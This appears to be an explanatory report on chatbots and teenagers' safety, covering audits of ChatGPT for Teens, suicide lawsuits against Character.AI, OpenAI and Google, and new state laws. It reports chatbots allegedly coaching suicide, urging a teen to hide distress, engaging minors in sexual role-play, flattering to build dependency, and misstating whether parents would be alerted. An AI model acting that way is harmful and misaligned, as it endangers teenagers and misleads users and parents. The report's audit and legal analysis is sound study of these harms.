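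These percentages overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because they count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. When Mock and colleagues compared individual versions, failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when they declined. The automated grading is another source of error. The grader matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of checks, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied, and agreement was weaker on whether a reply was good enough. Mock and colleagues also tested the models through developers' interfaces, so their results may not reflect filters that companies add to their own apps.

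On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. For the newest audit of a product made for teenagers, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 messages, about half before the launch and half after. ChatGPT generally refused to give dangerous instructions, and the clinical reviewers often thought the substance of its advice was good. The testers still rated it an unacceptable risk, mainly because it did not reliably direct teenagers to help. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, accepts funding from companies whose products it tests but keeps control of what it publishes, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

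### Sexual and romantic role-play

A chatbot may also give a harmful reply because company policy allows it. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot guidelines. According to Steyer (2025), in *AI Companies’ Race for Engagement Has a Body Count*, the guidelines allowed chatbots to have conversations with children "that are romantic or sensual", and the examples of acceptable replies to a minor described physical intimacy.

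By early September, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers, and directing teenagers to expert resources instead (DRG News, 2025). The announcement is evidence of a policy change, but not of how well the block works. Muse Spark's low failure rate in the test by Mock and colleagues is not evidence of that either, because it depended on the researchers' own prompt.

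Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and campaigns for legal limits on companion chatbots, writes that Character.AI, Nomi and Replika readily produced explicit sexual role-play when his organisation tested their safety for minors. In Clark's study, both companion bots and both Character.AI characters required users to confirm that they were 18, but continued the conversation when Clark gave a much younger age.

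ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, both before and after the launch of the teen version. But when testers talked as though it were their partner, it sometimes answered in that role. It also said it would not act out a violent scene, then did so in the next sentence. Its filter seems to catch direct requests for role-play better than implied ones.

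### Detecting risk in a message

The other safeguards all depend on detecting danger. A company can do this with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, or with the chatbot's own model. The teenager doesn't see the detection happen. A user can also undo it. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult.

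False alarms are hard to avoid because few users are in crisis at any one time. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 150 in every 100,000, showed signs of severe mental distress (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*). If a classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight would be right. These rates are hypothetical because OpenAI has not released data that would let outsiders check its individual safety features.

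A mistaken flag does little harm if it only adds a phone number to a reply, but it is much more serious if it sends a message to a parent. A company can therefore reasonably use a low threshold for adding the number and a higher one for messaging a parent.

### Referring to a crisis line

When a chatbot detects a crisis, it can give the teenager a crisis line number or suggest talking to a doctor or another adult. Three psychiatrists working with the Youth AI Safety Institute decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health test messages called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the messages from the accounts of supposed 13-year-olds before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched.

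| What the reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis line, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Results varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. ChatGPT named a crisis line in 88% of replies about suicide and self-harm before the launch and 77% after it. For depression, the share fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. None of the 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but 27 of the replies offered one. The institute worries that teenagers who keep seeing unneeded referrals will stop reading them.

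ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every reply to the 201 messages contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. A clinician would use the answers to judge how urgent the situation was, and a chatbot that doesn't ask has to rely on what the teenager volunteers.

The teen version may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. When a 13-year-old mentions low mood, encouraging them to talk to a parent may also sometimes be more useful than giving a crisis line. But ChatGPT gave no crisis line, professional or medical resource in about a quarter of the cases the psychiatrists had picked out.

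### Routing to another model

When a system classes a message as sensitive, the service can also pass the conversation to a more careful model. Farhat reports in *ChatGPT Safety* that OpenAI planned to send such conversations to GPT-5. The teenager stays in the same chat and may notice only a change of tone.

The large differences between models in the test by Mock and colleagues suggest that routing could help, but they don't show that it does, because the test never switched models partway through a conversation. The second model would have to respond to a conversation already shaped by the teenager and the first model. Routing also doesn't help a teenager whose hints the system misses. Nor did GPT-5 guarantee safety, since ChatGPT-5 was among the chatbots that Common Sense Media judged unsafe for mental health support. OpenAI has not published figures on missed cases or unnecessary switches,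 which would allow a better estimate of how much routing helps.

### Do better replies make teenagers safer?

There is good evidence that instructions and training can improve chatbots' replies to simulated teenagers, but very little on whether real teenagers are safer as a result. A referral, for example, helps only if the teenager reads it, believes it and acts on it, and if the person they contact can help. None of the audits followed a teenager through those steps.

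After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, replies were about half as long, but their language rose from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. Shorter replies are easier to take in during a crisis, but the more advanced language may have made some steps harder for a 13-year-old to understand.

OpenAI has released one figure on what teenagers do after a safeguard appears. In nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the user paused or left within five minutes, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many would have stopped anyway, and the figure doesn't measure whether those who stopped were safe.

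### Human review and alerts to parents

Human reviewers can catch false alarms before a company contacts a family. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a system in which software flags signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews each case. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. Parents and teenagers must first link their accounts. OpenAI has since added alerts about eating disorders.

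Review takes time, and reviewers cannot catch a case that the software never flags. OpenAI has not reported how often reviewers dismiss a real emergency. According to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025), the company prefers to send alerts even though it accepts that some will be false.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to find out what triggers an alert. Testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked them to parents and played four characters who spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert.

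OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, so much of the testing may have ended too early. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for longer. The results from those accounts are therefore still valid, but the usable test is smaller than it first appears.

Accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. Before the teen version launched, 541 messages that warranted a crisis resource led to two alerts, which came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, 251 such messages led to two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. Not every message without an alert is a miss, since a parent would not want 251 separate alerts. But a three-day delay is clearly a failure, and the post-launch alerts did not show when the conversation took place.

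The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might get no alert when first disclosing a crisis. The three-hour delay could also explain some of these results. According to the institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, alerts also don't help families who have not linked their accounts, and parental controls on social media have reached few families because parents don't understand or adopt them.

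### Should a chatbot tell a teenager's parents?

A chatbot can recommend a doctor, but a parent can make the appointment, remove dangerous objects and stay with the child overnight. Clark recommends that AI therapy services obtain parental consent, as human therapists must, and notify parents of signs of imminent risk. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

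However, teenagers who expect an alert may say less. Mock and colleagues cite research in which adolescents often feared that if they confided in a health professional, their parents would find out. A teenager with that fear could use an unlinked account or a different chatbot, and neither parents nor reviewers would learn anything. Alerts could therefore reach some families and still leave more teenagers hiding a crisis. None of the audits measured how many teenagers would avoid alerts in this way.

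In one of the institute's tests, a fictional girl wrote that her abusive father would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting such a father could put a real girl in greater danger. Parents can link an account only with the teenager's permission, as OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains, and the teenager can unlink it at any time. This protects a girl in her position, but it also lets a suicidal teenager keep caring parents from finding out. Letting teenagers choose another adult to alert in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, might help both teenagers.

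These objections are stronger against alerts for any mention of sadness than against alerts for imminent danger, when a teenager could die if nobody is told. In either case, teenagers need to know the rules for alerts before they confide in a chatbot. ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, even though the account was linked to a parent and alerts were switched on.

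## The deaths, the lawsuits and what the courts have decided

Families have sued over what chatbots wrote to teenagers, some of whom died by suicide. By early December 2026, no court had decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a teenager's death. Character.AI and Google settled the first cases, and the cases against OpenAI are still at an early stage. Most of what the public knows about these conversations therefore comes from the families' complaints, and the companies dispute much of it.

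A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) describes what they believe happened. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case. To decide, the judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and considers only whether they would justify a legal claim. If the case continues, the two sides exchange documents and messages. The judge can still end the case if the evidence is too weak, and otherwise it goes to trial. The main ruling in a teenager's case, from May 2025, came at the dismissal stage, so it contains no findings about what the chatbot did.

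### The suits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first case in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that, according to court documents, Setzer had a deep relationship with Character.AI bots and messaged one of them in the moments before his death. Garcia alleged that the relationship made him withdraw from his family and that Character.AI did not respond adequately when he began to write about self-harm.

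Garcia blamed the product's design as well as individual replies. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reports her allegation that Character.AI programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Character.AI answered that the Constitution protects the conversations as speech.

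Other families also sued. In a Texas case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In September 2025, families of girls aged 12 to 14 filed three more suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). The families who sued Character.AI, including some from Colorado and New York, variously alleged that its chatbots harmed teenagers' mental health, exposed them to sexual material and lacked adequate safeguards.

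In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings describe a "settlement in principle" but include no terms or admission of liability. By then Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for under-18s.

Companies settle strong and weak cases alike to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the settlement is poor evidence of who was responsible. It may also keep the public from ever seeing internal documents that a trial could have revealed, including any that show whether Character.AI tuned its characters to hold users' attention.

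### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide on 11 April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot acted as a "suicide coach". Their suit extended the litigation from companion apps to a general-purpose assistant that most US teenagers use.

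That November, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked for a single judge to manage their cases together with the Raines'. In their petition, which appears with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they wrote that the plaintiffs in all eight cases blamed the same features for fostering psychological dependency: memory that stores intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, persistent efforts to prolong the conversation, and constant availability. All eight cases concern GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Two involve minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, who also died by suicide.

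OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also cited messages in which he described having recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he had also told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenAI accused him of misusing the chatbot and breaking its terms of service, and that the family's lawyer called this response disturbing.

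In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and coordinated twelve cases. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids duplicated work and contradictory rulings without resolving who is right. Murphy paused most activity in the cases until a new judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

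More families have sued since. On 14 October 2026, lawyers filed a case on behalf of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents the family, alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations and convinced him that life was suffering. His father describes a few conversations over three months. The lawyers blame inadequate safeguards and a design that maximises engagement. They say he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause.

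If that account is accurate, OpenAI will find it harder to point to earlier suicidal thoughts than it did in the Raine case. But the family may face a different difficulty, because they object largely to ideas the chatbot expressed, which courts are less willing to treat as a product defect than, say, a missing age check.

### The suit over Google's Gemini

In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma Doe in court papers, sued Google over her conversations with Gemini on her school-issued computer. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), written by her lawyers, alleges that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She survived. She had come across Gemini in Google search results without looking for a chatbot, and within about three months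 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

The lawyers especially blame the absence of alerts. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports the family's claim that the school's monitoring software flagged a document she was writing, which allowed staff to intervene, while Google's products sent no alert. If this is true, a program that could see only part of what she wrote detected a danger that Google's system either missed or did not report. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

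The family also relies on California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026. Google offers Gemini in search as a way to find information, so the case may test whether the law's functional definition covers it. Emma's lawyers would have to persuade a court that a tool built into a search engine could meet a girl's social needs and sustain a relationship with her.

### How the legal claims work

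Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. A family has to show that the chatbot is a product, that its design was unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect caused the injury. To show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, families often point to a safer one the company could have used. Mock and colleagues' finding that a short safety prompt sharply reduced harmful replies suggests that safer designs are feasible, although they tested newer models on simulated teenagers.

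A defect is harder to identify in a language model than in a brake. As National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains, no programmer writes a particular reply, and developers often cannot tell why a model produced it. Families therefore tend to criticise choices the company made, such as how it trained and tested the model or whether it ended conversations that became dangerous.

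In a failure-to-warn claim, the family argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger, did not adequately warn users or parents, and could have prevented the harm with an adequate warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the risks. Evidence that a company knew of one danger may not show that it knew of another. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that a federal judge made this point in April 2026 when he refused to pause a suit over an adult's death, since OpenAI might have known different things about users harming themselves and users harming others.

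In a negligence claim, the family has to show that the company owed the user a duty of care and caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as that failure. The Lacey family relies on this rule, alleging that OpenAI violated California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Companies can reply that a user's misuse caused the harm, but this defence is generally weaker if they could have foreseen the misuse, and they can easily foresee that some distressed teenagers will confide in a chatbot.

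Consumer protection laws prohibit misleading or unfair business practices. Garcia's lawyers pointed to characters that insisted they were real people and to others labelled "Therapist" or "Psychologist".

### The May 2025 ruling

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to continue. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, goes through her order claim by claim:

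| Claim | Conway's decision |
|---|---|
| Defective design | Could continue where it concerned the app's design, not ideas or expression within it |
| Failure to warn | Could continue |
| Negligence | Could continue |
| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity with minors | Could continue |
| Deceptive trade practices | Could continue |
| Unjust profit from fees and the boy's data | Could continue |
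| Google's liability for its part in the product | Could continue |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed |

The claims against Google depended on its history with Character.AI's founders. They allegedly developed the technology at Google and left after it refused to release their chatbot. Google later supplied the new company with computing services. Garcia's lawyers cited warnings from Google employees in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway accepted that Google could plausibly have known the product was defective. Goldman, a critic of the ruling, notes that Conway could not yet consider evidence of what either company had done to address those warnings.

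He also attacks her distinction between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it, arguing that design choices are a form of expression and that nobody can discuss such an app's defects without discussing what it does. His objection is stronger for sycophancy and displays of affection, which consist of what the chatbot writes, than for a missing age check or reporting button, which a lawyer can describe without quoting a message. But a company can adjust sycophancy and displays of affection through training, which makes them look more like design. Conway did not have to decide whether each of these features counts as design or expression.

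A related dispute is whether a chatbot is a product. If it is a service, strict product liability normally does not apply. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. Courts have disagreed for years about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, one California judge decided that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined the features of several platforms one at a time. If the families lost this argument, they could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company had been careless.

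### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court-awarded damages. Character.AI argued that users have a right to receive a chatbot's output, so it did not need to show that the chatbot has rights of its own. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

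Garcia's lawyers replied that speech requires a speaker who intends to convey a message, and that a language model has no intentions in the human sense. They cited a case about a supposedly talking cat. The company dismissed that precedent as a humorous footnote that did not address the rights of listeners, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

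Conway did not decide whether Character.AI's output was speech. The Free Speech Center quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. Some reports nevertheless said she had ruled that the output was not speech.

Critics thought the judge should have treated the chatbot's output as protected speech. Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech and that the real question is whose speech they are. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, also argues that the ruling was wrong.

 

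The comparison with songs and games works only in part. A singer performs the same song for everyone, whereas a chatbot writes to one person, remembers what that person has told it and can respond to a statement about suicide. Talking to a chatbot is therefore more like talking to an adult who knows the teenager, and the First Amendment does not protect everything an adult might tell a child in private. But a rule that chatbot output is never speech would also go too far, because it could let a government ban chatbots from discussing subjects it dislikes.

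No higher court has settled the matter. Defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In July 2025, Conway denied a request for an early appeal, and the settlement then ended the dispute. The argument continues in a Florida federal case over a university shooting, in which a victim's widow has argued that free speech does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

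### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from civil claims over content that other people provide. If a user posts a dangerous message on a social network, the law usually prevents a victim from suing the network for publishing it. A chatbot company has more difficulty claiming this protection because no other user wrote the chatbot's reply.

Lawyers for another family in the Florida shooting litigation make this argument against OpenAI. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that the protection does not cover a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information. The law firm Houston Harbaugh sets out the likely counterargument, that a model resembles a search engine because it draws on a vast store of existing text. Character.AI might have a somewhat better argument than OpenAI because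 its users write the character descriptions, but its model still writes the replies.

The closest ruling came in March 2026, when a federal judge in California allowed an advertising case against Meta to continue on the theory that its AI tools had helped create unlawful advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note that if other courts agree, Section 230 may no longer protect platforms from claims over such content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came at the dismissal stage and does not bind other courts. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) says courts have already rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots, but the advertising ruling does not establish this.

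### What a chat log can show about one death

A company that loses its free-speech and Section 230 defences can still argue that its chatbot did not cause the death. The family generally has to show that it more likely than not did. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, but it does not have to be the only cause. A history of suicidal thoughts therefore does not settle the Raine case in OpenAI's favour, though it does make it harder to show that the conversations changed what happened.

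A complete log is good evidence of how the chatbot behaved. Lawyers can see whether it gave dangerous information, discouraged the teenager from telling a parent or ignored a plea for help, and whether its replies changed as the conversation grew longer. Together with internal records, the log may show whether the company's software detected the danger and what the company did next.

A chat log cannot show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. It also leaves out most of the teenager's life, including quarrels, bullying, illness and conversations with friends, unless the teenager mentioned them. What teenagers mention may be incomplete, and on a role-play site some of it may be fiction. Medical records and interviews with family and friends can fill some of the gaps, but grieving people are looking for an explanation and may remember events in a way that fits one.

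OpenAI presents the 100 or more referrals to help in the log as evidence that ChatGPT did what it should. The plaintiffs could read them as evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and then carried on with the conversation. To decide between these readings, a court would need to know what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals and whether anyone at the company learned of them.

Timing is also ambiguous evidence of influence. Sewell Setzer's last messages went to a chatbot, which shows that it mattered to him at the end. But people in a crisis often contact whoever they feel closest to, so a final conversation could influence a decision or follow one already made. It would be better evidence if a teenager's thinking came to follow the chatbot's replies over several months. The Habib family alleges such a change, but depression can also develop over months and alter what a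 teenager talks about.

Families whose children survived may also have to show a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a gambling case in which a federal court dismissed claims about addiction because New York's product liability law requires one. Under a rule like that, a teenager who became emotionally dependent on a chatbot but was not physically hurt might have no product liability claim.

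### Why the number of cases gives no rate

Stan counted more than 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI in June 2026, many of them about adults. Researchers can't tell from that number how dangerous chatbots are for teenagers. They would need to know how many teenagers use chatbots, how many of those users die by suicide, and how many would have died anyway.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that 6 million teenagers use a chatbot every day and that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 300 daily users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would probably have left conversations about their distress. If chatbots raised the risk by 10%, there would be 330 deaths, and if they lowered it by 10%, there would be 270. In all three scenarios, lawyers could find 20 families with disturbing chat logs.

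The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. A family has to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered and be willing to sue. The number of lawsuits may understate the harm, because some families never unlock the phone. It also leaves out teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to get help, because their families have no death to sue over.

Comparing suicide rates among users and non-users would be better, but not enough. In the Ontario survey, students who sought emotional support from AI were much more likely than others to have serious emotional problems, so they might have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbots helped them. Researchers would need to follow similar teenagers over time, and they would need a very large number because suicide is rare.

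A court can still hold a company responsible for one death, because that requires evidence about only one teenager and one chatbot. Legislators considering restrictions for all teenagers would find it more useful to know how often chatbots harm the teenagers who use them, which the lawsuits cannot show.

### The government suits

State governments can avoid part of the causation problem by suing over what a company told the public. Under consumer protection law, they generally have to show that a claim about safety was misleading, not that it led to a particular death. Kentucky took this approach against Character.AI in January 2026.

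On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues that ChatGPT is unsafe and blames it for suicides and for contributing to mass shootings. He also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. The states cite safeguards that are easy to get around and the age rating that OpenAI gave its app. They also allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependency, and collected children's data without proper consent.

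Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some of their demands, such as limits on developing AI models that can improve themselves, have little to do with teenagers. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. That may be true without answering the main allegation, since ChatGPT could be safer than its competitors and still less safe than OpenAI claims. Nine state courts were due to consider many of the same claims in parallel in mid-October, and they could reach different conclusions.

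The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is also examining how chatbots affect children and teenagers. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to provide information about their chatbots. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

Recent social media cases may encourage the states suing chatbot companies. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026, verdicts went against social media companies in New Mexico and California state courts over harm to minors. Meta then settled with state attorneys general in August. Those cases show that claims about design can succeed at trial, but they involved platforms that mostly display what other people post. Chatbot companies have a weaker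 claim to Section 230's protection, but the states have far less research on how chatbots affect teenagers.

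## What laws and companies now require for users under 18

US states have begun to regulate chatbots while the lawsuits continue. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of California's second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), on 1 July 2027. The newer laws restrict affectionate language, flattery and long-term memory, which researchers and grieving families had singled out as risks. Congress has considered banning AI companions for minors but has not done so.

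JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 chatbot bills introduced in more than 30 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and ten of the new laws contained rules specifically for minors. Legislators focused on minors partly because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

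### Which users and chatbots the laws cover

California enacted SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Some of its duties protect users of every age. A company that offers a chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The remaining duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company could avoid them by not finding out how old its users are.

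Adam's Law removes that incentive. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The second option would be unpopular with adults. The default limits stay in place until the operator actually knows that a user is not a child (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so a 40-year-old on a service that checked nobody's age would be limited to two hours a day. A company can escape most of the law by keeping minors out, but it must then determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

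Similarly, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) makes it unlawful to provide any of 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature unless the operator has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Colorado's 2026 law also requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy Colorado's and California's requirements, based on draft regulations that Colorado's attorney general released in August.

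The laws differ in which chatbots they cover. Adam's Law keeps SB 243's functional definition, which depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. New York's law has no such test and covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies as the conversation goes on. It exempts chatbots for customer service and for research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A general assistant that a teenager uses only for essays is therefore covered. The parties in the Gemini lawsuit may dispute whether a chatbot in a search engine can sustain a relationship, but that question would not matter under New York's definition.

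### The main rules compared

| Part of the product | California, SB 243 (from January 2026) | California, Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protection | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Minors and users of undetermined age | Minors and users of undetermined age |
| Identity | Notice if a user could be misled, and always for known minors | Repeated notices in language suited to children | No deception about being a machine |
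| Emotional language | No rule | No claims of emotion, romantic interest or a special bond | No claims of human emotion or a personal relationship |
| Praise | No rule | No disproportionate flattery | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Memory | No rule | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions |
| Notifications | No rule | Off by default | No rule |
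| Time | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour per session and two per day by default | No rule |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures for known minors | Reasonable measures | Banned |
| Crisis response | Referral to crisis services for all users | Referral, plus a parental alert or direct helpline access in imminent danger | No content that promotes or facilitates suicide |
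| Parental controls | No rule | Required | No rule |
| Independent audit | No rule | Every two years, the first by 2029 | No rule |

New York's new law leaves an earlier one in place. Since November 2025, the earlier law has required operators of AI companions to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's three special duties toward users known to be minors: the notice that the chatbot is AI, the break reminder, and the measures against sexually explicit content. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacements do not start until 1 July. Read literally, the two laws give California's minors fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. The duties that protect all users still apply, as do other laws on sexual material and unsafe products.

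### Identity and emotional language

Under Adam's Law, operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also take such measures to stop it from expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Chatbots should not discourage breaks, suggest that the child needs to return often, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. These rules would cover many of the emotional farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

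New York bans outputs that suggest the chatbot is a character who is human, is alive or experiences human emotions. It also bans stating or implying that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure. The state also classes emotional appeals, personal opinions and unsolicited questions about the user's feelings as unsafe features, and the attorney general can add others that simulate companionship.

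These rules could affect the two chatbots in Kim and colleagues' experiment differently. In New York, the affectionate chatbot's statement that it hated what had happened to the student would probably count as a claim to human emotion, and "super brave" as flattery. In California, the praise might be acceptable, since the law there restricts only praise that is out of proportion to the context. The plain chatbot would raise few problems under either state's rules.

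Fictional characters, which are common in young users' role-play on Character.AI, are a harder case because New York's wording explicitly includes them. A chatbot could help a 16-year-old write a detective story, but it might break the law by speaking as the detective. California's law has no separate rule against playing a fictional human, though it is unclear whether a character's claim to be human counts as the chatbot's own claim.

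The standard of compliance also differs. A Californian operator can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions, even if its model occasionally produces an inappropriate response. New York's definition covers a feature that generates a prohibited output, such as flattery, "at any point" during an interaction, and no company can guarantee that its chatbot will never flatter a teenager.

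### Memory, notifications and time

Under Adam's Law, companies must keep "persistent conversational memory" (the use of past conversations in future ones) off unless a parent turns it on. For users aged 16 and 17, a company can turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures, for example when the chatbot recalls earlier talk about a risky subject. These users can also return to a saved conversation, as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them.

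New York prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters if it comes from a previous session or is more than 12 hours old. A chatbot that asked on Friday how Monday's exam had gone might break this rule, because an exam could be a personal matter. Remembering that the user prefers short answers would probably be allowed.

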